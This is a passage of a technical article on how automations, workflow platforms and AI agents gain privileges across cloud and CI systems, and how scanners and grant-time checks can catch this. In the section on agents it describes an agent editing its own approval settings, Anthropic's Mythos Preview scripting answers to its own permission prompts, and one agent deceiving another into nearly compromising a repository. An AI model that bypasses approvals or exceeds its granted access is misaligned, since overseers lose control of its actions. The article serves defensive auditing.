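Google can be stricter than AWS about the use of existing resources. With OS Login, a user who logs in to a Linux server needs actAs on the server's service account, even if someone else attached that account earlier. AWS makes no comparable check when an automation updates a function's code. With the older login method, Google checks actAs when a user publishes a login key to the server, but does not check permissions at later logins.

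Google's permissions can also reach further than an administrator intends. If a company grants permission to impersonate service accounts at the project level, it covers every service account in the project. A service account in one project can also impersonate one in another, and so on from project to project, whereas role passing on AWS works only within an account. Domain-wide delegation extends beyond the cloud platform. It lets a service account act as any user of the company's Google Workspace, the suite that includes email and documents, including the most senior administrators. The company can limit the types of data the service account can access but not the users it can act as, and Google recommends avoiding the feature where possible.

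On Azure, companies often give a deployment pipeline the Contributor role, which can manage nearly every kind of resource but cannot create role assignments, so the pipeline can't directly grant itself more permissions. But a Contributor can run commands on a server, and if the server's managed identity can create role assignments, the pipeline can use it to make itself an owner. A system-assigned managed identity belongs to one server and starts with no permissions, so a pipeline that creates a server gains nothing from the server's identity until someone grants that identity a role. A user-assigned identity exists separately and may already have powerful roles. Contributor includes permission to attach any such identity within its scope, much like an AWS policy that allows iam:PassRole with a wildcard resource.

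Azure also differs in having two permission systems. Azure roles govern servers, storage and other resources, while Entra ID roles govern users and applications. An automation that manages applications in Entra ID may have no Azure role. If it can add a secret to an application that owns the company's Azure resources, it can sign in as that application and control them. The application's existing secrets keep working, so its users may notice nothing. An auditor who reviewed only the Azure role assignments would see the application listed as an owner, but not the automation that can sign in as it.

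## How escalation paths arise in workflow platforms

Workflow platforms store credentials for cloud accounts and for email, spreadsheets, code repositories and business applications. Anyone who controls a workflow's steps can use the workflow's credentials, often without holding any permission that an audit of the cloud account would flag. How much authority they gain depends on which identity the steps run under.

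### Whose authority the steps use

In Google Apps Script, a service for automating documents, spreadsheets and email, the person who causes a script to run is called the "active user". Google notes that this person may not be the "effective user", whose access the script runs with.

In Google Apps Script, an installable trigger starts a script at set times or after an event, and according to Google the script runs as the user who created the trigger. Suppose a finance manager creates a trigger that runs a script when someone submits a form. Anyone who can submit the form can then make the script act with her access, but only in the ways its steps allow. If the script looks up a submitted invoice number and emails the matching row to the submitter, they can read parts of a spreadsheet they cannot open.

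AI agents can work the same way. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent's maker can connect its tools with her own credentials, and the agent then uses them for everyone who talks to it. Microsoft warns that users may retrieve information or take actions that only the maker's account allows. An agent's users also have more freedom than the people filling in the form, because they can ask for anything and a language model decides how to use the tools.

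GitLab, which hosts code and runs pipelines, uses the identity of the person who triggers the work. Each job gets a token with the same access level as the user who pushed the commit, started the job by hand or owns the schedule, though the token works on fewer resources than that user's personal token would (GitLab, *CI/CD job token*). Users therefore can't gain access by triggering a pipeline, but they can by writing steps that someone with more access runs. For example, if a junior developer adds a line to a test script and a maintainer later runs the pipeline, the line runs with the maintainer's access. In *Low-Privilege CI Job Tokens*, alexbuijs (2024) of GitLab objected that tying the token to the user's access level violates least privilege, and proposed letting each project narrow the token's access.

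In Power Automate, Microsoft's low-code workflow tool, co-owners of a workflow (a "flow") gain part of each other's access through shared connections, which are stored sign-ins to services. According to Microsoft's *Share a cloud flow*, every owner can edit the flow's steps and use connections that another owner created, though only within that flow and without changing the credentials. An owner who has no access to a finance mailbox can therefore add a step that reads it through a colleague's connection.

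Finally, a workflow can run as the platform itself. In ServiceNow, which companies use to handle IT and staff requests, a flow can run as the System user, which can perform any database operation on any table. (ServiceNow elsewhere makes an exception for applications with their own administrator roles, such as human resources.) Anyone who can edit such a flow gains that access, and anyone who can trigger it gains whatever its steps pass on.

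Running every workflow as the person who triggers it would stop users from borrowing the author's access, but some workflows run with no user present to supply an identity. In Copilot Studio, agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail if an administrator blocks makers' credentials. A company can instead create an identity for one workflow, as it did with the deploy role. That identity has none of the unrelated permissions that a person collects over the years, but anyone who can edit the workflow can still use it.

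### Why permission to edit a workflow includes its identities

Let P(*r*) be everything the platform lets a workflow do as identity *r*. Suppose *e* can edit a workflow that runs under the identities *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. The editor can write steps that use any of them, so if the edited version runs,

P(*r*₁) ∪ … ∪ P(*r*ₙ) ⊆ Reach(*e*).

The editor's own policies need not include any of those permissions. The result fails if someone else must approve the edit first, or if nothing ever starts the workflow. P(*r*) can also be smaller than the identity's full permissions. For example, Apps Script prompts the user for a new authorisation when a code change adds a new service, so an editor can use only the services the user has already approved, but can change what the script does with them.

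ServiceNow's *User access to Workflow Studio flows* warns administrators that giving someone the flow_designer role, which allows editing flows, is equivalent to making that person an administrator, because flows can run as the System user. An auditor who searched only for people with the admin role would miss those who have equivalent access through flow_designer.

The platform better protects flows that run as the person who starts them. ServiceNow's *Flow roles* says that authors can give such a flow extra roles, but only roles they have themselves, and never administrator roles. Anyone who lacks one of the flow's roles can read the flow but not change it, and a copy of the flow loses the roles, so editors gain no role by editing. Flows that run as the System user lack this protection because they have no individual roles to compare.

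On GitHub, every user with write access to a repository can trigger workflows by default. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes how an attacker with access to the repository could exploit this, because GitHub ran the workflow file from the commit that triggered it. In our example, a developer could push a changed release workflow file to a new branch. If AWS accepts the repository's tokens from any branch, the changed workflow could use the deploy role before a colleague reviewed the change. In June 2026, GitHub previewed rules that let administrators decide who can trigger workflows and through which events (GitHub, 2026).

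The group of people who can edit a workflow may be larger than its owner realises. In Power Automate, an owner can add a SharePoint list (a shared table) as a co-owner of a flow, and everyone who can edit the list can then edit the flow. If the flow connects to a colleague's mailbox, a manager who lets a temporary worker edit the list may also be giving that worker use of the mailbox. Removing the step that reads the mailbox does not fully solve this, because Power Automate keeps the unused connection listed on the flow and an owner can use it again.

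An automation that can edit its own workflow is an especially clear violation of the invariant. GitLab does not let jobs use their job tokens to push changes to a repository unless a maintainer enables this. Even then, such a push does not start a new pipeline, so a job cannot immediately run its own changes. But the changes stay in the repository, so if the job altered the pipeline's steps and a maintainer later triggered the pipeline, the new steps would run with the maintainer's access.

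### The Dialogflow finding

In these examples, the customer could have worked out what the editor could reach from the platform's documentation. *Rogue Agent*, published by the data security company Varonis in July 2026, describes a case in which customers could not. It concerns Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service for building chatbots that handle customer support, banking and health care. Developers can add Python code, in Code Blocks, to the playbooks that guide an agent's conversations. This requires only the dialogflow.playbooks.update permission, which an administrator can limit to a single agent.

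Google ran the Code Blocks of every agent in a project in one shared environment, which customers could not inspect or control. Code from one agent could replace a file that the environment used to run every agent's code. Varonis' researchers, working in their own Google Cloud account, found that an attacker could then read conversations, including earlier messages, and make an agent send false messages, such as a request to sign in again. The malicious code would keep running even if the attacker then restored the original playbook.

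Permission to edit one agent was therefore enough to control every agent in the project that used Code Blocks. An administrator who had limited the permission to one agent could not have known this. The finding does not show that an attacker could take over the rest of a customer's project. The researchers also obtained credentials for the environment's service account, but that account belonged to Google and had few permissions.

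Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google said that it had "fully mitigated" the issue, knew of no compromised customers and required no action from them. Varonis also knew of no attacks, but Google's logs did not record the replacement of the file, so an attack could easily have gone unnoticed. The fix does not show whether someone used the flaw earlier. According to Varonis, both companies recommend that customers check past playbook updates for anything suspicious.

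Dialogflow had two other flaws that made it a confused deputy, letting editors act with its authority. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in webhooks, which agents use to call other services. A developer who could edit an agent's webhooks could make them use the access token of Dialogflow's own service identity, and so go from permissions over one agent to permissions over the project. Google fixed this on its servers in February 2025. Tenable, a security company, found a similar problem with agents' tools, which ran under the same broad service identity. People who could edit a tool could use it to call programs on Google Cloud that they had no permission to call themselves.

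OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* describes a simpler mistake. Dialogflow did not properly check users' authorisation when they imported playbooks, so someone with certain roles could import a malicious one and potentially take over the whole project. Google patched this on March 15, 2026. Neither database entry lists any action for customers to take. Even before the fixes, tightening an agent's policies would not have repaired a check that Google's own software failed to make.

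### Privileged workflows that run outsiders' code

Every attacker described so far needs some permission to edit, but people without that permission can also trigger some workflows. On GitHub, anyone can copy a public repository (a "fork"), change the code and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept the change. Maintainers often want a workflow to test or label each pull request.

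GitHub has two triggers for running workflows on pull requests, and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how they differ. With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the proposed change, which a stranger may have written. For pull requests from forks, it therefore gives the workflow a read-only token and withholds the repository's other secrets. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the project's own default branch. Since the maintainers control that file, GitHub gives the workflow access to secrets and a token that can make changes.

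The pull_request_target trigger is safe for a workflow that only adds a label. The problem arises when a maintainer wants to test a stranger's pull request and the tests need a secret, such as a password for a private package registry. The maintainer chooses pull_request_target to get the secret, then adds steps that download the proposed code and run its tests. The workflow file is still trustworthy, but the stranger controls the tests, which run with the project's secrets and token. Developers call this a "pwn request".

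Astral, which makes Python tools, says that the compromises of the software projects Ultralytics, tj-actions and Nx all began with well-known weaknesses such as dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions. Two security developers at the Python Software Foundation wrote in November 2026 that these triggers had "repeatedly" caused incidents, as quoted in Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026).

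*github actions security in python packages* (2026) counts 7,025 repositories of Python packages whose workflows use dangerous triggers, and 102,235 whose workflows have excessive permissions. Both figures are upper bounds on the number of exposed projects, because they come from scanning workflow files, and a scan cannot detect protective settings that a project keeps elsewhere, such as a read-only default for its token. The paper also counts 49 published security advisories about GitHub Actions. Eight concern dangerous triggers, while 27 concern template injection, in which a workflow inserts outside text, such as a pull request's title, into a command. A stranger can exploit template injection even if the workflow never downloads the proposed code.

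GitHub has tightened the trigger in stages:

- In November 2025, it changed how it protects the secrets of an environment, meaning a deployment target such as production. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) says that it now compares the rules for pull_request_target with the project's default branch. It had previously compared them with the pull request's own branch, which a stranger can name.
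- In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard download step, actions/checkout, that refuses to fetch a fork's proposed code in these workflows. A workflow can still fetch the code with another command, and a maintainer can switch the protection off.
- The most recent change addresses the trigger itself. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would refuse the trigger from that date unless a policy explicitly allowed it. Private repositories are not affected.

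The default block is the strongest of these because it does not depend on recognising the unsafe step. It does not protect projects that allow the trigger, and many of those will run outsiders' code with access to secrets, since those are the projects that need the trigger. Other triggers carry the same risk, including one that starts a workflow when someone comments on an issue.

### Workflows that start more privileged workflows

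GitHub advises projects to split such work into two workflows. The first runs the stranger's code without secrets and saves the results in a file, called an artifact. The second, which has access to secrets, starts when the first finishes, reads the file, and posts the results. The stranger's code never runs alongside the secrets as long as the second workflow treats the file purely as data. If the second workflow runs a program from the file, the stranger's code can reach the secrets.

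Workflows can also influence each other through a cache, where they keep downloaded packages to save time. If an unprivileged workflow puts a tampered-with package in a shared cache, a privileged one might later use it. GitHub now gives workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` read-only access to the default branch's cache, although a project can override this.

In ServiceNow, a flow can start another flow as a subflow, which runs with its own roles. ServiceNow removes those roles when control returns to the parent flow. The parent never holds the subflow's roles, but it may still benefit from them. Suppose a low-privileged parent starts a subflow that can reset passwords. If the subflow resets the password of any account the parent names and returns the new password, the parent can get into any account. If the subflow only emails a reset link to the account's owner, the parent gains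 no access. The subflow's roles are the same in both cases, so an auditor has to check what it accepts and returns.

### Steps that share a machine

One step in a workflow can also gain another step's authority. GitHub runs the steps of a job on one machine, called a runner. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, everything on the runner is in the same trust domain by default, and credentials are stored in settings and files that every process on the machine can see.

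Suppose the company's release workflow runs a security scanner in the same job as the step that signs in to AWS with the deploy role. The scanner doesn't need that role, but an attacker who compromises the scanner can look for the role's credentials on the runner and use them.

Workflows usually refer to a third party's step by a version tag, which the step's owner can point at different code. According to Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references*, an attacker used compromised credentials in March 2026 to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of the GitHub step for Trivy, a scanner, to malicious commits. The malicious code ran first and then let the scan continue, so the workflows appeared normal.

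A company can avoid redirected tags by naming an exact commit, which nobody can change afterwards, but it then stops getting fixes automatically. GitHub later added its protection against pwn requests to older versions of the download step. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that workflows following a supported major-version tag received the protection automatically, while those that named an exact commit had to be updated.

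Splitting the workflow into jobs on separate machines prevents the scanner from reaching the deploy role's credentials. This does not help if the compromised step is the one that builds the code, because the deploy job will still send the tampered build to AWS. The separation can also fail if the company runs its own machines and reuses them. GitLab warns that with some configurations a job can steal other jobs' tokens, and advises against running jobs directly on a shared machine without isolation.

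### Agents that can change their own approval settings

Coding agents often ask a person before they run a command, and a settings file lists the commands they may run without asking. Teams find it convenient to keep this file in the project folder, but the agent's job includes editing files in that folder. If the software treats the settings file like any other file, the agent can add a command to the list and then run it without approval. This violates the second condition of the bounded invariant, because the agent's permissions let it change its own ceiling.

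Anthropic's Mythos Preview did something close to raising its own privileges when it wrote a script to answer its own permission prompts. A reviewer might miss an edit that raises an automation's privileges if it appears among dozens of legitimate changes to other files.

Making the settings file read-only closes the most direct route, but the agent might still be able to modify the program that reads the file or start a second agent with different settings. The Dialogflow flaw was similarly dangerous because customers' code could overwrite part of the software that ran it. GitHub assumes that the AI agents in its Agentic Workflows, which run inside GitHub Actions, will try to read and write things they should not. It runs the agent in a container, an isolated part of the machine, and puts the firewall and the programs that hold credentials in separate containers. The agent can see most of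 the machine's files but cannot change them.

### Agents that ask more privileged agents

Isolation of this kind limits what an agent can do itself, but the agent may still be able to send a request to another agent with more authority, as in the earlier example of an email that led a finance agent to make a payment. Antipov (2026), in *«Агент против агента»*, reports a case from Google in which one AI bot deceived another and almost compromised a code repository. Antipov calls it the first known attack in which one agent recruited another.

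The first agent needs only a way to send text that the second agent will read. Whether the request succeeds may depend on the second agent's judgement, which is less predictable than a subflow's fixed steps.

An agent can get a similar result from an ordinary workflow. Suppose a ServiceNow agent has only the roles of the employee it works for, and it starts a flow that has been assigned payroll roles. ServiceNow runs the flow with the payroll roles, because a flow's own roles override the roles the agent inherited from its user. This is useful if the flow does one narrow thing, such as telling the employee how much holiday she has left. But if the flow returns the record of any employee the agent names, the agent can read every employee's record. ServiceNow advises removing the assigned roles from flows that should have only the user's access.

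## Finding escalation paths before they are used

To catch such paths in advance, an auditor has to determine whether automation *a* can ever obtain permission *p*, given the current permissions and the rules for changing them. In the notation used so far, this means determining whether *p* is in Reach(*a*). Computer scientists studied this question for operating systems in the 1970s and proved that no single method can answer it for every system. Today's tools answer it for a simplified model of one platform, so their results depend on what the model leaves out.

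### Why no general method exists

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer system as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might give Joe the right to read a file if Sam owns it.

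A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands would put that right in a cell that did not hold it before. Owners can always give away rights to their own files, so Harrison and colleagues recommend deleting trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. For an automation, this means leaving out the human administrators, because the auditor wants to know what the automation can obtain without their help.

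The safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system and every starting table. The proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that a set of access-control commands can imitate any such machine:

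1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the machine's position on the tape.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
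4. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.

The right that represents the final state then appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every system could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine finishes, which is impossible. The same method produces a single system, with fixed commands, whose safety no algorithm can decide for every starting table.

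The theorem still allows an answer for a particular company's account, or for a whole class of simpler systems. The question is decidable if no command can create anything, though checking a large table could take impractically long. It is also decidable if each command performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues did not think such systems very realistic, because a program could not create a file and record its owner in one step. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected the original analysis of how hard this case is, which had wrongly assumed that deleting things never helps a right to spread. The general question remains undecidable even if deletion is banned, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

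The take-grant model restricts the rules much further. It represents a system as a graph, where an arrow from one subject or object to another lists the rights the first has over the second. If *a* has the "take" right over *b*, *a* can acquire any right that *b* has. If *a* has the "grant" right over *b*, *a* can give *b* any right that *a* has. The only other rules let a subject create a new subject or object, or give up a right.

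*A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) showed that a program can decide safety in this model in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of new objects. Because rights spread only along take and grant arrows, the program only has to search for a suitable chain of them. The model can't express many of the limits real platforms use, such as permission to pass one named role to one service. But the take right is close to what an automation gains when it takes over another identity on AWS, and most practical tools look for chains of such takeovers.

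### Following takeovers until nothing changes

The practical method starts with the identities that the automation controls, adds every identity that those can take over, and repeats until a round adds nothing. Let *K*₀ contain the automation's run-as identity. Then

*K*ₙ₊₁ = *K*ₙ ∪ { *j* : the identities in *K*ₙ can take over *j* }.

The search stops when *K*ₙ₊₁ = *K*ₙ. Reach(*a*) is then everything that the identities in the final set can do. Every round except the last adds at least one identity, so an account with 200 identities needs at most 200 rounds.

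The search has to consider the identities in *K*ₙ together, because some takeovers need permissions from more than one. For example, one role may be able to change a function's code while another can invoke the function. The search must also treat an identity that can rewrite its own policy as an administrator. It also has to account for deletions, since an identity that can delete its own permissions boundary gains whatever permissions the boundary was blocking.

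Suppose the company with the release workflow has six roles on AWS. The deploy role can replace the code of the customer function, which runs under the execution role. That function now also sets up storage for new customers, so the execution role can pass a provisioning role to CloudFormation. CloudFormation uses the provisioning role to create each customer's storage and a function that backs up the storage every night under a backup role. The administrator role's trust policy still lists the backup role, because an engineer once needed that access for an emergency restore. Support staff use a support role, which can take on the deploy role to rerun a failed release.

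| Round | Role added | How the workflow takes it over |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Deploy role | The workflow signs in to AWS with it |
| 1 | Execution role | The deploy role puts new code in the customer function |
| 2 | Provisioning role | The execution role passes it to CloudFormation with a template of the workflow's choice |
| 3 | Backup role | The template creates a function that runs the workflow's code under this role |
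| 4 | Administrator role | The backup role takes it on, as the trust policy allows |
| 5 | Support role | The administrator role adds itself to the support role's trust policy |
| 6 | None | The search stops |

The support role's permission to take on the deploy role is irrelevant here because it lets support staff reach the workflow, not the reverse.

The workflow's ceiling contains the permissions of the deploy and execution roles, so the invariant fails in round 2. The link to remove is the one from the execution role to the provisioning role. The search would then stop after round 1 with only the two roles that the company meant to entrust to the workflow. Removing the backup role from the administrator role's trust policy instead would keep the workflow from becoming an administrator, but the workflow could still take over the provisioning and backup roles, which are both outside its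 ceiling. Cutting the link between the deploy role and the execution role would stop the workflow from releasing software.

The company would need another way to set up storage, perhaps through a service that accepts only a customer's name and always uses the same template. It should also run the search again, because several permissions can support the same link. For example, the execution role might be able to update existing CloudFormation stacks (groups of resources built from templates). If one of those stacks already uses the provisioning role, the execution role can act through that stack without passing any role. To break the link, the company would then have to remove both the permission to pass the provisioning role and the permission to update the stack.

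*TAC* (2023, substantially revised in 2026) applies this method to AWS. It draws 219 templates from a manual review of more than 14,000 AWS operations, and each template describes a way for permissions to flow from one kind of entity to another. Its program applies the templates repeatedly and reports an escalation only when it finds a specific sequence of steps. On a real company's configuration with 251 entities and 2,826 permissions, the program finished within 40 seconds.

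### Comparing policies with a solver

Searching for escalation paths requires knowing what each policy allows, which can be hard to tell from the text. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe a message queue whose policy seems to accept messages from only one source. The policy's condition requires every source listed in a request to match the allowed source. A request that lists no source also meets the condition, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

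Zelkova, an AWS tool, avoids such mistakes by translating policies into logical formulas. Each formula has variables for the requester, the action and the resource, and is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A request satisfies the formula if it matches at least one "allow" statement and no "deny" statement. The formula also includes the policy's conditions, such as a range of IP addresses.

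To compare two versions of a policy, Zelkova uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Suppose the engineer at our company proposes the wildcard in the deploy role's policy. With the other permissions left out, the two versions are:

Old: action = PassRole ∧ resource = execution-role

New: action = PassRole ∧ resource matches *

The solver looks for a request that satisfies

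New ∧ ¬Old.

The solver searches for a request that the new version allows and the old one did not. If none exists, the new version grants no additional access. Here the solver finds one, in which the deploy role passes the administrator role. The search covers all possible requests without trying them one by one, so when it finds none, that result also applies to roles that the company has not created yet.

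Wildcards make the problem hard in theory, and some questions could take impractically long. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or a policy contains something the tool can't handle. A company that uses such a tool to approve changes should treat "unknown" as a failure.

AWS offers customers similar comparisons through IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a pipeline that runs two of them whenever a developer proposes a change to a template containing policies. CheckNoNewAccess compares the proposed policy with a reference policy and fails if the proposal allows anything more. CheckAccessNotGranted fails if the proposal allows any action from a list of sensitive actions. In the example, a developer tries to let a server's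 role pass an administrator role and delete database tables. Both checks fail, and the pipeline posts the results as a comment on the proposed change.

The reference can be the previous version of the policy or a fixed document. A fixed document is safer over time, because a comparison with the previous version accepts everything that earlier reviewers let through. AWS suggests a reference that allows everything and then denies the dangerous permissions, so any proposal that grants one of them fails. For the release workflow, the reference could deny passing any role except the execution role.

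These checks protect the company only if it acts on the results. Administrators can also edit policies by hand in the AWS console, where comparing the new version with the old one is optional, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. An administrator in a hurry can save the change without comparing the versions.

Comparing individual policies also misses how they combine. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni et al., 2025) describes a role in one account that requests a file from a storage bucket in another. AWS allows the request because the bucket's policy grants access to the role's account, without naming the role, and the role's own policy allows it to read the bucket. A tool that checked whether each policy on its own allows this role would find that the bucket's policy does not, and wrongly conclude that AWS would refuse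 the request.

Barnett and colleagues therefore built a model of how AWS combines all its types of policy, using Zelkova for the individual policies. In about 1,500 test cases covering the possible combinations, the model's decisions always matched the real system's. The tests also uncovered two cases that AWS's documentation had described incompletely. Amazon uses the model internally, for example to check changes to organisation-wide limits before applying them. When the paper appeared, AWS was still building versions for customers.

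Even a perfect model of AWS's decisions covers only what each identity can do now. If a colleague gives the execution role administrator rights, as in the earlier example, a check on the deploy role's policy will still pass. The company has to run the comparison on every identity the workflow can take over, and it needs the search to find them. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, an Amazon paper, similarly notes that finding escalation risks often requires analyzing how resources in different services relate, as well as reasoning precisely about policies.

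Some commercial tools now combine the two. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (July 2026) announced a version of BloodHound Enterprise that evaluates six types of AWS policy together and displays the results as chains of takeovers. At launch, it covered only the services that the company's testers most often use to escalate privileges or move between identities.

### How many paths the tools find

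In September 2021, Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* tested four open-source tools on 31 known AWS escalation paths. PMapper found 22, Pacu 21, Cloudsplaining 19 and AWSPX 14. Together they found 28. One of the three paths they all missed was updating an existing CloudFormation stack, the second way from the execution role to the provisioning role in our example.

Those scores are for each path in its simplest form, with all the necessary permissions in one policy and all other conditions met. In real accounts, the permissions can be split across policies. Cloudsplaining and AWSPX examined one policy at a time, so they could miss an identity that got permission to pass roles from one policy and permission to start servers from another. Only PMapper and AWSPX followed chains of more than one step.

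By December 2025, Pathfinding.cloud listed 65 known escalation paths. Datadog Security Labs found that every open-source tool it evaluated missed the same 27 of them (42%). It attributes the gap to unmaintained tools and to developers who have not seen the latest research. The catalogue lists which tools detect each path, so a company can look up which paths its own scanner will miss.

The researchers behind *TAC* measured how often three of the older tools missed an escalation in three sets of test cases:

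| Test cases | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic configurations | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| The 31 Bishop Fox paths | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 2 real company configurations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers' own program missed none of the escalation paths. Both real configurations contained an escalation of five or more steps, about as long as the one in our worked example, and none of the older tools found either. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that tests with short paths overstate how well the tools work. The new program's perfect score also calls for some caution. A language model generated the synthetic configurations from published descriptions of escalation, and the researchers checked them by hand, so a kind of path that nobody had described would probably be missing from both the tests and the templates.

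Newer scanners may do better on old paths. *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths*, a 2026 comparison from haitmg.pl, reports that the scanners' coverage ranged from 7% to 93%. Its author also wrote one of the scanners, cloud-audit, and many of the paths came from that scanner's catalogue. On the 32 paths from Bishop Fox's collection, a different scanner, Prowler, found the most, 31. PMapper found only 14 of those 32, although it had found 22 of 31 in 2021, so scores from different tests are not directly comparable.

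A tool also finds fewer escalation paths when it has access to only part of the configuration, as is often the case in an outside audit. For this, *TAC* includes a second program in which the customer answers yes-or-no questions about which entities hold which permissions. It missed 27% of the synthetic escalations when it was limited to 100 questions per case and the simulated customers declined to answer some of them.

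### How a clean scan can be wrong

If a scanner reports no escalation paths, it has found none of the kinds on its list in the configuration it read. The configuration may still contain a kind that nobody has added to the list. *TAC* predicts that new templates will be needed as AWS adds services, but they can be added without changing the search itself.

The account can also change after the scan. A precise tool leaves out paths that would not work today, such as one through a function with no role, but that path opens if someone later attaches a powerful role to the function. Pacu and Cloudsplaining list such dormant paths too, partly because they do not check every prerequisite. This produces more false alarms, but Bishop Fox considers the dormant paths worth knowing about. An engineer with the list can see which later changes would be dangerous.

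*TAC* recommends scanning every proposed change to a company's policies before deployment. This works for changes that go through a code repository, but someone fixing an outage is more likely to edit a role directly in the AWS console. The company therefore also needs to scan the live account after each change.

Conditions in policies create a similar problem, because their effect can depend on facts that a scanner does not have. For example, a policy may accept requests only from the company's own network. The release workflow would fail that condition because it runs on GitHub's machines, but code that it deploys to the customer function would pass if the function runs inside the company's network. Other conditions depend on tags, the labels customers attach to resources. In one of AWS's examples, a user can start and stop only the servers whose owner tag matches the user's name. An automation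 that can also edit tags could make any server match. None of the four tools in the 2021 test fully evaluated conditions when searching for escalation paths.

Stored credentials are harder still to include, because a graph built from policies does not show where people have left keys, such as the token that the agent at PocketOS found. The 42% figure does not include these paths. A cautious auditor can assume that any file or setting the automation can read might contain a key, and add links to the identities whose keys could plausibly be there. Some of these links will be false, and the company can remove them after checking the files.

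An AWS scanner also misses takeovers on other platforms, such as an edit to the workflow file on GitHub. To include those, the company has to add GitHub's permissions to the same graph. The scanner would still miss an AI agent that persuades a more privileged agent to act for it. Finding such cases takes separate tests of how the agents respond to untrusted text.

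## Checks made when a permission is granted

A grant-time check runs when someone tries to create or assign a permission and can refuse the change before it takes effect, whereas a scan can find an escalation path only after the permission that opens it exists. Kubernetes compares the new permission with those of whoever is granting it. When the recipient is an AI agent, Microsoft's Entra ID compares the new permission with a fixed list.

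### The rule in Kubernetes

Kubernetes manages a group of servers as a cluster, which administrators divide into namespaces, perhaps one for each team. Programs in the cluster run under service accounts. A Kubernetes role is only a list of permissions, unlike an AWS role, which is an identity. A separate object, called a binding, gives the role to users, groups or service accounts, either in one namespace or across the whole cluster.

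Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* sets two conditions for changing these objects (RBAC stands for role-based access control):

- Anyone who creates or changes a role must already hold every permission in it, at the same scope.
- Anyone who creates or changes a binding must already hold every permission in the role it refers to, at the binding's scope.

Scope matters because a permission that is harmless in one namespace can be dangerous across the cluster. Suppose a user can list Secrets, the objects where Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys, only in her team's namespace. She cannot write a cluster-wide role that includes that permission.

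Kubernetes lets a user write or assign a role only if she already holds every permission in it, with two exceptions. The "escalate" verb lets her write a role containing permissions she lacks. The "bind" verb lets her assign a role without holding its permissions, and an administrator can limit this to particular roles. The Kubernetes API enforces these rules even if the cluster uses another system to authorise requests.

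The security blogger raesene tested this check in Kubernetes with two service accounts that could both create cluster-wide bindings. The first tried to bind cluster-admin, the built-in role that allows everything, and Kubernetes rejected the request with an error about "attempting to grant RBAC permissions not currently held". The same request succeeded from the second account, which also had the bind verb. An auditor who searched only for permission to create bindings would have rated the two accounts as equally dangerous.

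### Why role edits cannot enlarge a group's permissions

The two conditions are strict enough for a proof by induction. In the proof, a permission consists of an action, a type of resource and a scope. A cluster-wide permission includes the same permission in every namespace, and a wildcard includes everything it could ever match.

Let *G* be a group of identities, none of which holds escalate or bind. Let *U*ₙ be all the permissions that the members of *G* hold between them after they have made *n* edits to roles and bindings. The claim is that, for every *n*,

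*U*ₙ ⊆ *U*₀.

This is true at the start, when *n* is 0. Suppose it is true after *n* edits, and a member *g* makes the next one. There are three cases:

1. If *g* writes a role, Kubernetes accepts it only if *g* already holds every permission in the new version. Members who have the role can gain only permissions that *g* had, and those are in *U*ₙ.
2. If *g* writes a binding, *g* must already hold everything in the role. The members who receive it again gain only permissions in *U*ₙ.
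3. If *g* deletes a role or a binding, nobody gains anything, because Kubernetes, unlike AWS, has no rules that deny access.

In each case *U*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *U*ₙ, and therefore *U*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *U*₀.

The argument requires that no member of *G* can acquire escalate or bind. Both are permissions like any other, and neither is in *U*₀, so neither can be in *U*ₙ. Members therefore cannot exempt themselves from the check by editing roles. An identity with a wildcard verb holds both permissions, so it cannot belong to *G*.

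Kubernetes can also build a combined role automatically from every cluster-wide role that carries a certain label. If a member of *G* writes a new role with that label, Kubernetes adds its permissions to the combined role. The member must already hold those permissions, so the first case covers this. Writing the rule that selects the labels requires either escalate or full rights over every resource. Full rights include escalate, which no member of *G* has, so no member can write such a rule.

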